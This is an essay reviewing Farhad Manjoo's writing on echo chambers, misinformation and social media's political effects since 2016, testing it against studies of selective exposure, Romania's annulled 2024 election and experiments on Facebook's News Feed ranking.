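# Farhad Manjoo on social media, misinformation and political power since 2016

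## Manjoo's 2008 book and the idea that people choose their own facts

Farhad Manjoo is an American journalist, born in South Africa in 1978, who writes about technology, media and politics. Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", worked at the online magazine Salon until 2008, then wrote a technology column for Slate and spent a few months at The Wall Street Journal. In January 2014 they joined The New York Times to write its technology column, State of the Art. They became an opinion columnist in 2018 and left in 2023. From late 2016 on, many of their columns treated social networks as a political force that could change what people believe and whom they elect.

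Much of the thinking behind those columns goes back to Manjoo's *True Enough: Learning to Live in a Post-Fact Society* (2008). In it, Manjoo asked why spin and thoroughly discredited stories still persuaded people when more people than ever were recording events with laptops and digital cameras. Manjoo argued that Americans had begun to sort themselves into echo chambers, groups whose members mostly hear views they already share, and that these groups now disagreed about facts as well as opinions. On this account, misinformation (false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows they are false) owes much of its success to its audience.

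In 2011 the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser offered a better-known explanation, which he named the "filter bubble". This is the narrowed view of the world that software produces when it personalises what each user sees. The software, called a recommendation system, predicts how a user will respond to each item and chooses what to show based on those predictions, as Facebook does with posts. In a passage that the Dayton Daily News quotes, Manjoo says that his book and Pariser's deal with similar issues. The books do overlap, but in *True Enough* people do most of the filtering themselves.

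### Choosing what to hear

Manjoo compares the old American news business to a dinner party. In *…And Nothing But the Truth*, an extract from the book in Cornell's alumni magazine, television anchors such as Walter Cronkite are the hosts and steer the conversation. Then the guests get up and turn the evening into a cocktail party, where people can stay with their own friends all night and a man yelling that NASA never landed on the moon can draw a crowd.

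Manjoo's worry about the second party is selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with what one already believes. The tendency is old, but people had little chance to act on it when there were only a few outlets. In a 2008 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Convenient Untruths*, Manjoo called blogs, talk radio and cable news "side doors" around the big newspapers and networks, and said that they made selective exposure matter more than it used to.

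As evidence that people choose their own facts, Manjoo relied on a laboratory study that the psychologists Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun published in 1967. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) describe the design in *Information Avoidance*. Participants listened to recorded speeches obscured by noise, which they could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Some speeches supported a link between smoking and cancer and others rejected it. In four experiments, smokers worked harder to clear the speech that rejected the link, and nonsmokers worked harder to clear the one that supported it. Brock and Balloun also tested religious messages. People who said they often prayed made less effort to hear an attack on Christianity, though this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only three of the four experiments.

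The design is neat because pressing a button takes a little effort, so it reveals what people want to hear without asking them. Manjoo told WNYC that the smokers wanted to listen *only* to the reassuring material, but the experiment showed just that they were more eager to hear it than the other speech. In an earlier test, *Cognitive dissonance, sensitivity, and evaluation*, Feather found instead that smokers were more interested than nonsmokers in information about smoking and lung cancer, and no more inclined to reject the news that smoking was harmful.

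Manjoo's more recent evidence came from a 2006 experiment in which Shanto Iyengar of Stanford and Richard Morin of the Washington Post asked people to rate their interest in news headlines. One group saw only the headlines, while another saw them beside a randomly chosen logo from Fox News, NPR, CNN or the BBC. A Fox logo tripled Republicans' interest in stories about Iraq or national politics, while no logo affected Democrats nearly as much. Surprisingly, the preference carried over to travel and sports, where partisans have no obvious stake. Manjoo takes this as a sign that people had become addicted to their preferred spin. It could also reflect trust in a familiar brand, and the experiment can't really separate the two explanations.

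### Seeing different things in the same evidence

The second part of Manjoo's argument is that people with opposed loyalties see different things in the same evidence. Because of this selective perception, he argues, showing everyone the same material wouldn't fix the problem, though it would if selective exposure were the only cause.

The classic demonstration is *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril's 1954 study of a football game between Princeton and Dartmouth. Princeton won the game, played in November 1951, but its star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg. Hastorf and Cantril first gave a questionnaire to students at both colleges. 86 percent of the Princeton students said Dartmouth had started the rough play, compared with 36 percent of the Dartmouth students, 53 percent of whom blamed both sides. The researchers then showed the same film of the game to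 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they noticed.

| Average infractions counted | By Dartmouth's team | By Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about Princeton's conduct, so their entire disagreement was about Dartmouth's. *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), Rauner Library's account from Dartmouth's archives, describes how the college sent a complete print of the film to Norris Williamson, an alumnus. He watched it, could not find the fouls he had read about, and wired the college to ask for the missing part.

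The study shows that the groups disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. The referees had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, so the Princeton students' view may have had some basis. The students also saw the film weeks after the game, when both campus newspapers had already told them whom to blame, so some of the apparent difference in perception may have come from what they had read.

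Manjoo finds the same split in opinion polls. In 2004, Swift Boat Veterans for Truth ran a television advertisement alleging that John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, had lied about his Vietnam medals. Among people who saw it, 68 percent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they found it believable, and 73 percent of Democrats found it unbelievable. In early 2006, 56 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the economy was in excellent or good shape, and the gap remained when Pew compared people with similar incomes. Manjoo reads these answers as sincere reports of "different realities". Some probably were, but someone who disliked President Bush could also call the economy poor just to express that dislike, and a telephone poll would record that answer the same way as a sincere one.

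When people can't settle a question by looking, they turn to experts, and Manjoo thinks this fails too. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *True Enough* draws on "peripheral processing", a term from persuasion research for judging a message by surface cues, such as the speaker's title or manner, when one is unable or unwilling to weigh the argument. At the cocktail party, a woman in a lab coat gives medical advice, and her listeners judge it by her coat. The book's extended example is the belief that Republicans stole the 2004 election. In *Farhad Manjoo, "True Enough"* (2008), a discussion on the online forum the WELL, Manjoo said that the evidence showed George W. Bush had won squarely and that many of the arguments for theft failed close scrutiny. The people making those arguments were on the left, so the book's account of gullibility was not limited to the right.

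Good journalism doesn't repair the damage, because opposed partisans each tend to think that neutral coverage is biased against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper documented this effect in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* in 1985. They showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair, the pro-Israeli students gave the programmes an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7.

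Part of that gap came from different standards. A viewer who thinks the truth is nearly all on one side will find a balanced report unfair. But the students also remembered the programmes differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42 percent of the references to Israel as favourable and 26 percent as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16 percent as favourable and 57 percent as unfavourable. Each side expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against it. In both groups, the students who rated themselves most knowledgeable saw the most bias.

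Reviewers of *True Enough* made this effect sound more universal than it is. Boing Boing's 2008 review, *True Enough*, said that people with no stake in a debate see no bias either way, but the neutral students averaged 3.8, on the same side of the midpoint as the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues had also tried the experiment with supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan after the 1980 election. They found no general tendency to see hostile coverage, apparently because few of those people felt strongly. The effect needs strong feelings, but where they exist it completes Manjoo's argument, because a partisan who thinks the mainstream press is hostile has a good reason to get news elsewhere.

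### The column of 2 November 2016

Six days before the election between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, Manjoo updated the book's argument in a State of the Art column, "How the Internet Is Loosening Our Grip on the Truth". In the opening, which beSpacific's *Commentary* reproduces, Manjoo asks whether the losing side will believe the result. Manjoo blames the internet for distorting the country's grasp of the truth and says many people have "burrowed into our own echo chambers of information". Steele (2016), in *Recommended Reading*, a weekly list on the technology site Engadget, summarized Manjoo's complaint that people can now find "facts" online to support nearly any stance.

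The column's main statistic is a Pew survey in which 81 percent of respondents said that partisans differed about "basic facts" as well as policies. That figure measures what people think of their fellow citizens. Someone with an accurate view of the economy can still say, correctly or not, that the two parties can't agree on it. The polls in the 2008 book are better evidence of actual disagreement about facts.

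Manjoo also returns to the subject of cameras in the column, saying that more photographs and documents of an event haven't brought people closer to agreement about it. They had given WNYC a reason in 2008. Once everyone knows that software can alter a picture, anyone can dismiss an unwelcome picture as a fake, so Photoshop does more to give people an excuse to disbelieve real images than to fool them with false ones.

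Experiments give this some support even where nobody suspects forgery. Golman and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two pieces of research, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they don't. Each group rated the research it disliked as weaker, and the groups ended up further apart. Golman and colleagues also cite work by Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein showing that rational people can also move apart. Two people with very different beliefs about which sources are honest can each respond sensibly to the same report and move in opposite directions. So more evidence need not produce agreement, though this doesn't show that it usually increases disagreement.

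### How the argument has held up

Many experiments have tested selective exposure. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled the available laboratory and field studies. In the typical design, people state a view and then pick articles from a list, half of which support that view. Across the studies, people moderately preferred material that agreed with their views, with an effect size of d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation. Dolores Albarracín, a co-author, told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

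The preference varied a lot around that average. It was stronger when a view touched people's values or they held it with conviction, as is often the case in politics. In experiments on abortion, Çıbık (2023), in *Avoiding Dissonant Information*, measured what American respondents would pay to avoid information that contradicted their beliefs and found a strikingly high proportion willing to avoid it. But in Hart and colleagues' data, the preference reversed when the opposing information was useful for a task, such as preparing for a debate.

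People read differently at home than in a laboratory. In 2021 the political scientist Andrew Guess matched Americans' survey answers to records of the websites they had visited in 2015 and 2016. Most people in both parties had fairly moderate news diets that included plenty of visits to mainstream sites and general portals. The diets of Democrats and Republicans overlapped heavily, though less in the election year. A small group of committed partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites. This suggests that a few people live in echo chambers, rather than "many of us", and that Manjoo's cocktail party analogy overstates how many people keep to their own corners.

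Manjoo's view that people choose their own facts holds up better. In a 2023 paper, Ronald Robertson and co-authors compared what Google Search showed a group of American users around the 2018 and 2020 elections with what those users clicked on and visited. The users chose more partisan and more unreliable news than the search results had offered them. For search, at least, users' choices seem to matter more than the software, as one would expect from the 2008 book.

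The book's pessimism about corrections has not held up well. Manjoo told WNYC that there was little point in telling people their truth is not true, because they wouldn't believe it. In the following decade many writers went further and assumed that corrections backfire, leaving people more convinced of the false claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) tested corrections on dozens of politically charged issues with thousands of participants, and found none that reliably backfired. People generally moved toward the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Changing someone's answer in a survey experiment is easier than reaching them in ordinary life, but people are evidently more responsive to evidence than Manjoo supposed.

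Manjoo said in 2008 that conservative blogs formed a tighter network than liberal ones and that people on the right relied more heavily on theirs. The claim sounded partisan at the time but has held up well. *Epistemic Crisis*, a later study of links and sharing among news sites, describes right-wing sites as a distinct and insular community, and those from the centre to the left as a single network around the traditional professional press.

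The remaining claim, in the column's title, is that the internet loosened our grip on the truth. Boing Boing's reviewer liked the book but doubted this part, pointing out that for centuries large numbers of people "knew" that Jews used children's blood in Passover bread and that phrenology worked. The experiments Manjoo cites strengthen the doubt. The football film dates from 1951, the static from 1967 and the Beirut broadcasts from 1982, so they show that selective exposure and selective perception are real, but not that going online made either one stronger. Manjoo's main evidence for that was a polling trend. Democrats and Republicans judged the economy alike in the 1990s and no longer did by 2006, but much besides the internet had changed in American politics by then.

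## How social networks help political outsiders

Manjoo changed the diagnosis in *Social media's globe-shaking power* (2016), published two weeks after the column on the internet and the truth. By then Trump had been elected, and many people in Silicon Valley were blaming misinformation. Google and Facebook had just announced that fake-news sites could no longer earn money through the companies' advertising. Manjoo calls the new rules worthwhile but thinks it would be a mistake to stop there, because the dangers of fake news are "just a symptom" of something larger. The column is about what like-minded people can do once they have found one another, whereas *True Enough* was about what they come to believe when they keep to their own company.

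### The argument of the column

Manjoo starts with the size of Facebook, which about 1.8 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population, were using every month in late 2016. A social network becomes more powerful as it grows because it depends on interactions among its users. Someone with a rare opinion may know nobody nearby who shares it, but among 1.8 billion people there are bound to be thousands who do.

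Once people have found each other, they can organise. They make memes, publications and "entire online worlds" without needing a party, rich donors or a friendly newspaper. Manjoo argues that social networks have in this way undone old political advantages such as fund-raising and access to advertising. Finally, a politician notices the group's energy and uses it to win elections. Manjoo's examples of such groups are the white supremacists of the American "alt-right", supporters of Brexit, Islamic State, and hacker collectives in Eastern Europe and Russia.

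If one American adult in a hundred holds an opinion, those people could form an online community of more than two million, but they would be too few to win elections on their own. The last step of the argument therefore works only if the marginal groups were much bigger than anyone realised or could win over people outside them.

Manjoo's argument doesn't depend on software that decides what people see. They don't mention Facebook's ranking of posts in the column, and a network that listed every post in order of time would help outsiders just as much if enough people used it. Removing false stories or changing the ranking therefore wouldn't stop social networks from helping outsiders in this way. Manjoo seems to accept this. They describe lies on Facebook as "a problem that could potentially be fixed" but say that the network's scope is what should frighten people who like an orderly world.

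### Why people might suddenly speak up

Clay Shirky, a New York University professor who studies social networks, gave Manjoo a reason to think the marginal groups were bigger than they looked. He described pluralistic ignorance, in which people hold a view without knowing how many others share it. His example was white ethnonationalism. A man yelling about immigrants at the television in his basement did not know how many other men were doing the same, so the view stayed private.

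Shirky also used the idea of the Overton window, the range of views that people can voice publicly. Manjoo defines it by what the mainstream media think acceptable to discuss. Joseph Overton, who worked at a Michigan think tank, was thinking more about which policies a politician could support without losing office. Pluralistic ignorance can keep the window from moving, because politicians avoid a subject that seems unpopular and the public takes their silence as a sign that it is. According to Shirky, the internet broke this cycle on the left as well as the right. He thought Bernie Sanders's campaign against Wall Street would have been unthinkable for a Democrat ten years earlier.

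A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Imagine 100 towns, each with 1,000 adults. In every town 200 adults privately hold some disreputable opinion, but they differ in how much company they need before they will admit to it:

- 10 will say it regardless.
- 40 will say it once they can see 100 people who agree.
- 150 will say it once they can see 2,000 people who agree.

While people can hear only their neighbours, 10 people in each town voice the opinion. That is too few to prompt anyone else to speak, so a visitor would guess that 1 percent of the town held the opinion, when the true figure is 20 percent. If all the towns join one network, the 10 outspoken people from each add up to 1,000, which is enough to prompt the group of 40 in each town to speak. They raise the total to 5,000, which is enough for the groups of 150. In the end 20,000 people say openly what only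 1,000 said before, though nobody has changed their mind or read a false story.

Small changes to the numbers can have large effects. If the groups of 40 had needed to see 1,100 people instead of 100, nothing would have happened. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots and other crowd behaviour in 1978, and it lends some support to Manjoo's claim that the effects of so much connection are unpredictable.

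The example also assumes that people make the mistake of judging an opinion's popularity by the number of people who voice it, not by their share of the population. The 1,000 voices on the network are still only 1 percent of the 100,000 adults, so anyone who thought in proportions would have learned nothing new. If the 10 outspoken people in each town were the only ones who held the opinion, they would see the same 1,000 allies and might well conclude that the country agreed with them. A large network can therefore make a view look more popular than it is, as well as reveal that a view is already popular.

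Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea, though not the part social networks play in it. Shortly before the 2016 election, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organisation on behalf of Americans in strongly Republican states. People were less willing to accept if they expected someone else to learn of their choice. That reluctance disappeared when the researchers told them beforehand that Trump was certain to win their state. The information made people think such views were more popular, which was apparently enough to make them more open about holding them.

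### The cases Manjoo cites

Manjoo supports the argument with several recent upsets, some of which fit it better than others. The best example is Rodrigo Duterte, a mayor who won the presidency of the Philippines with what Manjoo calls a huge army of online supporters, even though his opponents vastly outspent him. Manjoo says that organising on Facebook played a major role in the vote for Brexit, but serving cabinet ministers and several national newspapers also campaigned to leave the European Union. Islamic State used social networks to recruit fighters from around the world, which shows how well the networks connect scattered people. But a militant group can do a great deal with a few thousand recruits, and a presidential candidate needs far more supporters than that.

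Trump and Sanders both relied on online movements to challenge the leaders of the parties whose nominations they sought. Sanders lost, and Trump had already been famous for decades and a television star for much of the previous decade. Once Trump won the nomination, he also had the Republican Party's organisation and its loyal voters.

The outsiders in these cases all did better than expected, which is why the cases came to mind. Manjoo mentions one clear failure, Howard Dean's campaign for the Democratic nomination in 2003, but treats it as an early sign of the networks' power. To know whether social networks help outsiders, one would also have to count the candidates who gathered a large following online but did poorly. It would also help to count outsiders who won without such a network, such as Alberto Fujimori, an agronomist who won Peru's presidency in 1990 though few Peruvians had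 heard of him a few months earlier.

The boldest claim in the column comes from Ian Bremmer, the president of Eurasia Group, a political risk forecasting firm. "If it wasn't for social media, I don't see Trump winning," he told Manjoo. Manjoo also cites Trump's own remarks on *60 Minutes* and writes that social media played "a determining role". These opinions are not evidence of what would have happened without social media. Bremmer's claim is plausible but very hard to check, because fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election, so almost anything that helped Trump a little could have been decisive.

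### What studies of votes have found

Researchers have since tried to measure some of these effects. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, the economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) began with the narrower question of how many fake stories people saw. They collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Facebook users had shared the 115 that favoured Trump about 30 million times and the 41 that favoured Clinton about 7.6 million times.

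Allcott and Gentzkow then surveyed 1,200 people after the election and asked whether they remembered particular headlines. Because memory is unreliable, the list included some fake headlines that the researchers had invented. About 15 percent of people recalled a typical fake story that had actually circulated, and about 14 percent recalled a typical invented one. The difference, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, is the share who had probably seen the story and remembered it. The stories in the survey averaged 386,000 shares. Scaling up to the 38 million shares in the whole collection, the researchers estimated that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 fake stories. Two rougher methods based on web traffic gave 0.64 and about three visits per adult.

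The traffic figures leave out people who read a headline on Facebook without clicking, and the survey leaves out stories that people saw and forgot. Still, Allcott and Gentzkow reasoned that if a fake story were about as persuasive as a television campaign advertisement, which shifts vote shares by around 0.02 percentage points, the stories they collected would have moved the result by hundredths of a point. That is less than Trump's margin in Michigan, the closest of the three states, which he won by about 0.2 points.

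This supports Manjoo's decision to treat fake news as secondary, but the same survey casts some doubt on their claim that social networks had "subsumed and gutted" the mainstream media. In the survey, 24 percent of people named cable television as their most important source of election news, 19 percent named network television and only 14 percent named social media.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, is the most direct test of the larger claim about outsiders. Fast mobile internet reached regions in different years, so the three economists could compare how opinion and votes changed in places that got it earlier and later. They used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 and the results of 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries. Where governments did not censor the internet,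 the arrival of fast mobile service lowered people's approval of their government. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populists in opposition gained them, while other opposition parties made no gains.

Manjoo's argument predicts that last result, since a general dislike of governments should have helped every opposition party. But the economists measured mobile internet coverage, which brings much more than Facebook, and they favour a different explanation. People with mobile internet became more aware of actual corruption, for instance after the leak of offshore financial records known as the Panama Papers. Some of the new populist voters may have learned about their government rather than about how many people agreed with them.

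Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied Twitter in the United States and found the opposite of the effect Bremmer had in mind. Twitter took off at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2007, and the home counties of its early users there had more Twitter users for years afterwards. Before Twitter existed, these counties had voted much like comparable ones. In 2016 and 2020, Trump's vote share was about 0.2 percentage points lower in a county with 10 percent more Twitter users, probably because Twitter's users leaned left and their posts put off some moderate voters. The effects on earlier presidential elections and on races for Congress were limited. If this is right, who uses a network matters at least as much as how many people do, which the column's emphasis on scale leaves out.

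Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and many co-authors, some of them at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for an experiment. They paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people who did so for only one week. They reported in 2024 that leaving either network made people less politically active, mainly online. It had almost no effect on whether they voted, how they felt about the opposing party or whether they thought the election was legitimate. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

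The experiment is strong evidence about what six weeks of Facebook does to one person's politics, but Manjoo's claim is harder to test this way. The people who left Facebook still lived in a country where almost everyone else had stayed, and where Facebook had already had more than a decade to affect which candidates ran and what they dared to say. Any shift in the Overton window would have affected them too.

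### Romania's annulled election

Shirky told Manjoo in 2016 to expect more "insurgent candidates". Călin Georgescu, who ran for president of Romania in 2024, seemed to fit that forecast. In *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*, Kliment (2024) describes him as an eccentric and little-known former soil scientist whose support had been in single digits. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. He came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024, with nearly 23 percent of the vote.

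The Constitutional Court at first let the result stand. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports which, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), described manipulation of TikTok in Georgescu's favour, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state. The Jersey Evening Post's *Romania's top court annuls presidential vote won by far-right candidate* (2024) describes the alleged interference as a Russian campaign that used thousands of accounts on TikTok, Telegram and other platforms. On 6 December the court unanimously cancelled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

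If the allegation is true, somebody faked part of the crowd in Romania, whereas the cases in Manjoo's column involve real people discovering that they are not alone. But a faked crowd can also draw out real supporters. In the hypothetical towns, 1,000 invented accounts would bring out the cautious groups just as well as 1,000 sincere ones, and the people who then spoke up and voted would be real.

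Romanian officials have given somewhat different reasons for annulling the election. Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026) reports an interview with the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, who named three grounds: violations of voters' rights, violations of candidates' right to be elected, and disregard for the rules on campaign finance. The judges had been struck by a candidate's spectacular rise in popularity with declared campaign spending of zero.

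In late November 2026 the current president, Nicușor Dan, said that the court had annulled the election because of opaque funding and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not because of Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). He clarified the same day that he was speaking strictly about the law. ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026) records his view that Russia may still have tried to manipulate the vote. On 3 December he said that a forthcoming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

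Two years after the annulment, the Romanian public still lacks the most important evidence. In an anniversary analysis for Adevărul, *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026), Florentina Grigore writes that there is no full official account of who intervened and how, and that each political camp has settled on its own explanation. In an interview with Novacovici and Hera, *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale* (2026), Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history.

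The legal proceedings may not settle the matter either. Georgescu went on trial in September 2026, but Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) shows that the central accusation concerns an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment, so a conviction would reveal little about how he won his votes. Marin's *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also opened a criminal file on the annulment itself after receiving 600 complaints.

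The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania sent classified documents about large campaigns of disinformation (false or misleading claims spread to deceive), allegedly amplified by bots (accounts run by software). According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), the Commission was still asking the company for evidence in October 2026. TikTok has reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024. This confirms that organised deception took place, but not that it won Georgescu the first round.

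The objection to Manjoo's own list also applies to Romania, which people remember as an example because the outsider came first. The rerun in May 2025 helps somewhat, since the authorities had barred Georgescu and TikTok was under close scrutiny. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported Georgescu, took about 41 percent in the first round, far more than Georgescu had. He then lost the second round to Dan, who ran without a party. Anger at the annulment probably added to Simion's vote, and he already led a large party. Still, fake accounts seem unlikely to have created most of the demand for a candidate like Georgescu.

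## How Facebook's News Feed chooses what people see

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. Social networks could help political outsiders even if Facebook listed every post in chronological order instead. "Can Facebook Fix Its Own Worst Bug?", Manjoo's April 2017 cover story about News Feed for The New York Times Magazine, is their fullest case that recommendation systems matter in politics. Manjoo interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, and members of the News Feed team. Axios' *How Facebook wrestles with dominance* (2017) quotes Manjoo's judgment that it would be only a slight exaggeration to call News Feed "the most influential source of information in the history of civilization".

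### How the ranking works

When someone opens Facebook, the software first gathers the posts it could show from the friends, groups and pages they follow. Manjoo puts the number at about 2,000, far more than most people will read. For each post, the software predicts how likely the person is to like it, comment on it, share it or respond in other ways, based on what they have done with similar posts. It then combines these predictions into one score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

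In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, such as a comment, and each w is the weight that Facebook gives to that response. The real system has many more terms. As an illustration, take two invented posts and some invented weights:

| Invented post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a comment (weight 5) | Chance of a share (weight 10) | Score |
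|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local report on a school budget | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| False rumour about a candidate | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The rumour goes first, although this reader is only half as likely to like it as the budget report. If every response had a weight of 1, the budget report would go first, with a score of 0.23 to the rumour's 0.20. The order therefore depends on the weights, which people at Facebook choose. According to Manjoo, the News Feed team made such choices by measuring what users did, and left out ethics and judgment.

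### Clickbait and congenial falsehoods

Manjoo's example of the team fixing a mistake is clickbait, meaning headlines that withhold or exaggerate something to win clicks. A system that rewards clicks will promote these headlines. But Facebook also paid people to rate the posts in their feeds, and the raters disliked clickbait even though people kept clicking on it. Engineers then looked for signs of the same dislike in ordinary users' behaviour. One was a short reading time, since someone who returns to Facebook a few seconds after opening a link probably didn't find what the headline promised. In 2014, Facebook began ranking such links lower, along with links that many people clicked but few discussed or shared.

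In the illustration, this amounts to subtracting the probability that the reader will regret the click. If a clickbait story starts at 0.80, like the rumour, and has a 0.60 chance of regret, its score falls to 0.20, below that of the school budget story.

Manjoo's central argument is that the same correction may do nothing about misinformation. People reject clickbait on reflection, but they may still want a false story that suits them. If the chance that the reader regrets the rumour is 0.05, its score falls only to 0.75 and it stays at the top. Learning users' preferences more accurately doesn't help if those preferences are the problem. Manjoo concludes that Facebook may have to start "ignoring the likes and dislikes of its users", which it had never done.

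Manjoo thought that by 2017 Facebook had built a machine that learned how people filtered the news and did the filtering for them. The premise that people filter the news comes from *True Enough*. The smokers who pressed a button to clear the static from a reassuring speech wanted to hear it, and a good recommendation system would have cleared the static for them. Selective perception makes the problem worse, because a loyal partisan may sincerely rate a false story as accurate and its correction as biased.

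In a 2019 study, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted various news sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than fake-news and hyperpartisan sites, and their combined ratings came close to those of professional fact-checkers. This suggests Facebook could have used its users' opinions to rank some of the worst sources lower in the News Feed.

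A test on Twitter supports Manjoo more. For a 2025 paper, Smitha Milli and co-authors asked users about posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts hostile to the other party, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, there was less anger but also some sign of a stronger echo chamber.

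### Zuckerberg's replies and the 2015 study

Two days after the 2016 election, Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result (Poynter, 2016). The following year, he said he regretted the remark. In February 2017, two months before Manjoo's article came out, he published a long open letter that treated misinformation and sensationalism as real problems. He proposed banning less and showing people more perspectives, including fact-checkers' opinions, because the line between hoaxes, satire and opinion was not always clear. The letter also described a new signal that a headline was probably sensational, which was that people became less likely to share the story after reading it. This is a sensible test for clickbait, but it would miss false stories that people still want to share after reading them.

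Zuckerberg conceded less about the filter bubble. Manjoo reports that he told analysts the theory sounded good but was untrue. He was relying on a 2015 study in Science by three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic. They tracked the news links seen by 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and measured how much news from the other side was lost at each stage.

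People missed most news from the other political side before any ranking took place, because their friends mostly agreed with them. About 24 percent of the political and other serious news that liberals' friends shared came from the other side, compared with about 35 percent for conservatives' friends. The ranking then made such stories about 8 percent less likely to appear for liberals and 5 percent less likely for conservatives, relative to stories from their own side. Liberals' choices about what to click reduced these stories by a further 6 percent, and conservatives' choices by a further 17 percent. The researchers concluded that individual choices mattered more than the ranking.

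Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the communication scholar Christian Sandvig, pointed out that for liberals the study's own figures showed the reverse. They also objected to the sample, because people who state their politics on a profile are unusual. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, also describe them as a small minority of active users. The two causes are hard to separate because Facebook's software learns from clicks, and people click more on whatever the software puts at the top.

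The study is nevertheless evidence against a strong version of the filter bubble theory. It does less to weaken Manjoo's 2017 argument, which assumes that users' choices are the main problem.

### Changing the feed during the 2020 election

Meta and the outside academics who ran the 2020 deactivation experiment also ran several experiments on ranking. Each lasted from late September to late December and included more than 20,000 consenting Facebook users.

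In the simplest experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. People found it duller. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37 percent more. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. But it also contained about 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, so Facebook's ranking was apparently limiting content from such sources during those months. The chronological feed did not detectably change people's political knowledge,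 positions on issues or affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party's supporters.

A second experiment removed all reshared posts, which reach users because a friend passed them on. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that people then saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan stories. CITAP notes in *The 2020 election on Facebook* that polarization did not change significantly and that people ended up knowing less about the news. The reshared posts had evidently included a good deal of accurate news.

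Nyhan and colleagues tested the effects of echo chambers directly. Using Facebook's estimates of each user's politics, they lowered all posts in the feed from friends, groups and pages on the user's own side. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what people saw. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and posts from politically mixed sources made up most of the difference. The researchers tested eight measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all of them.

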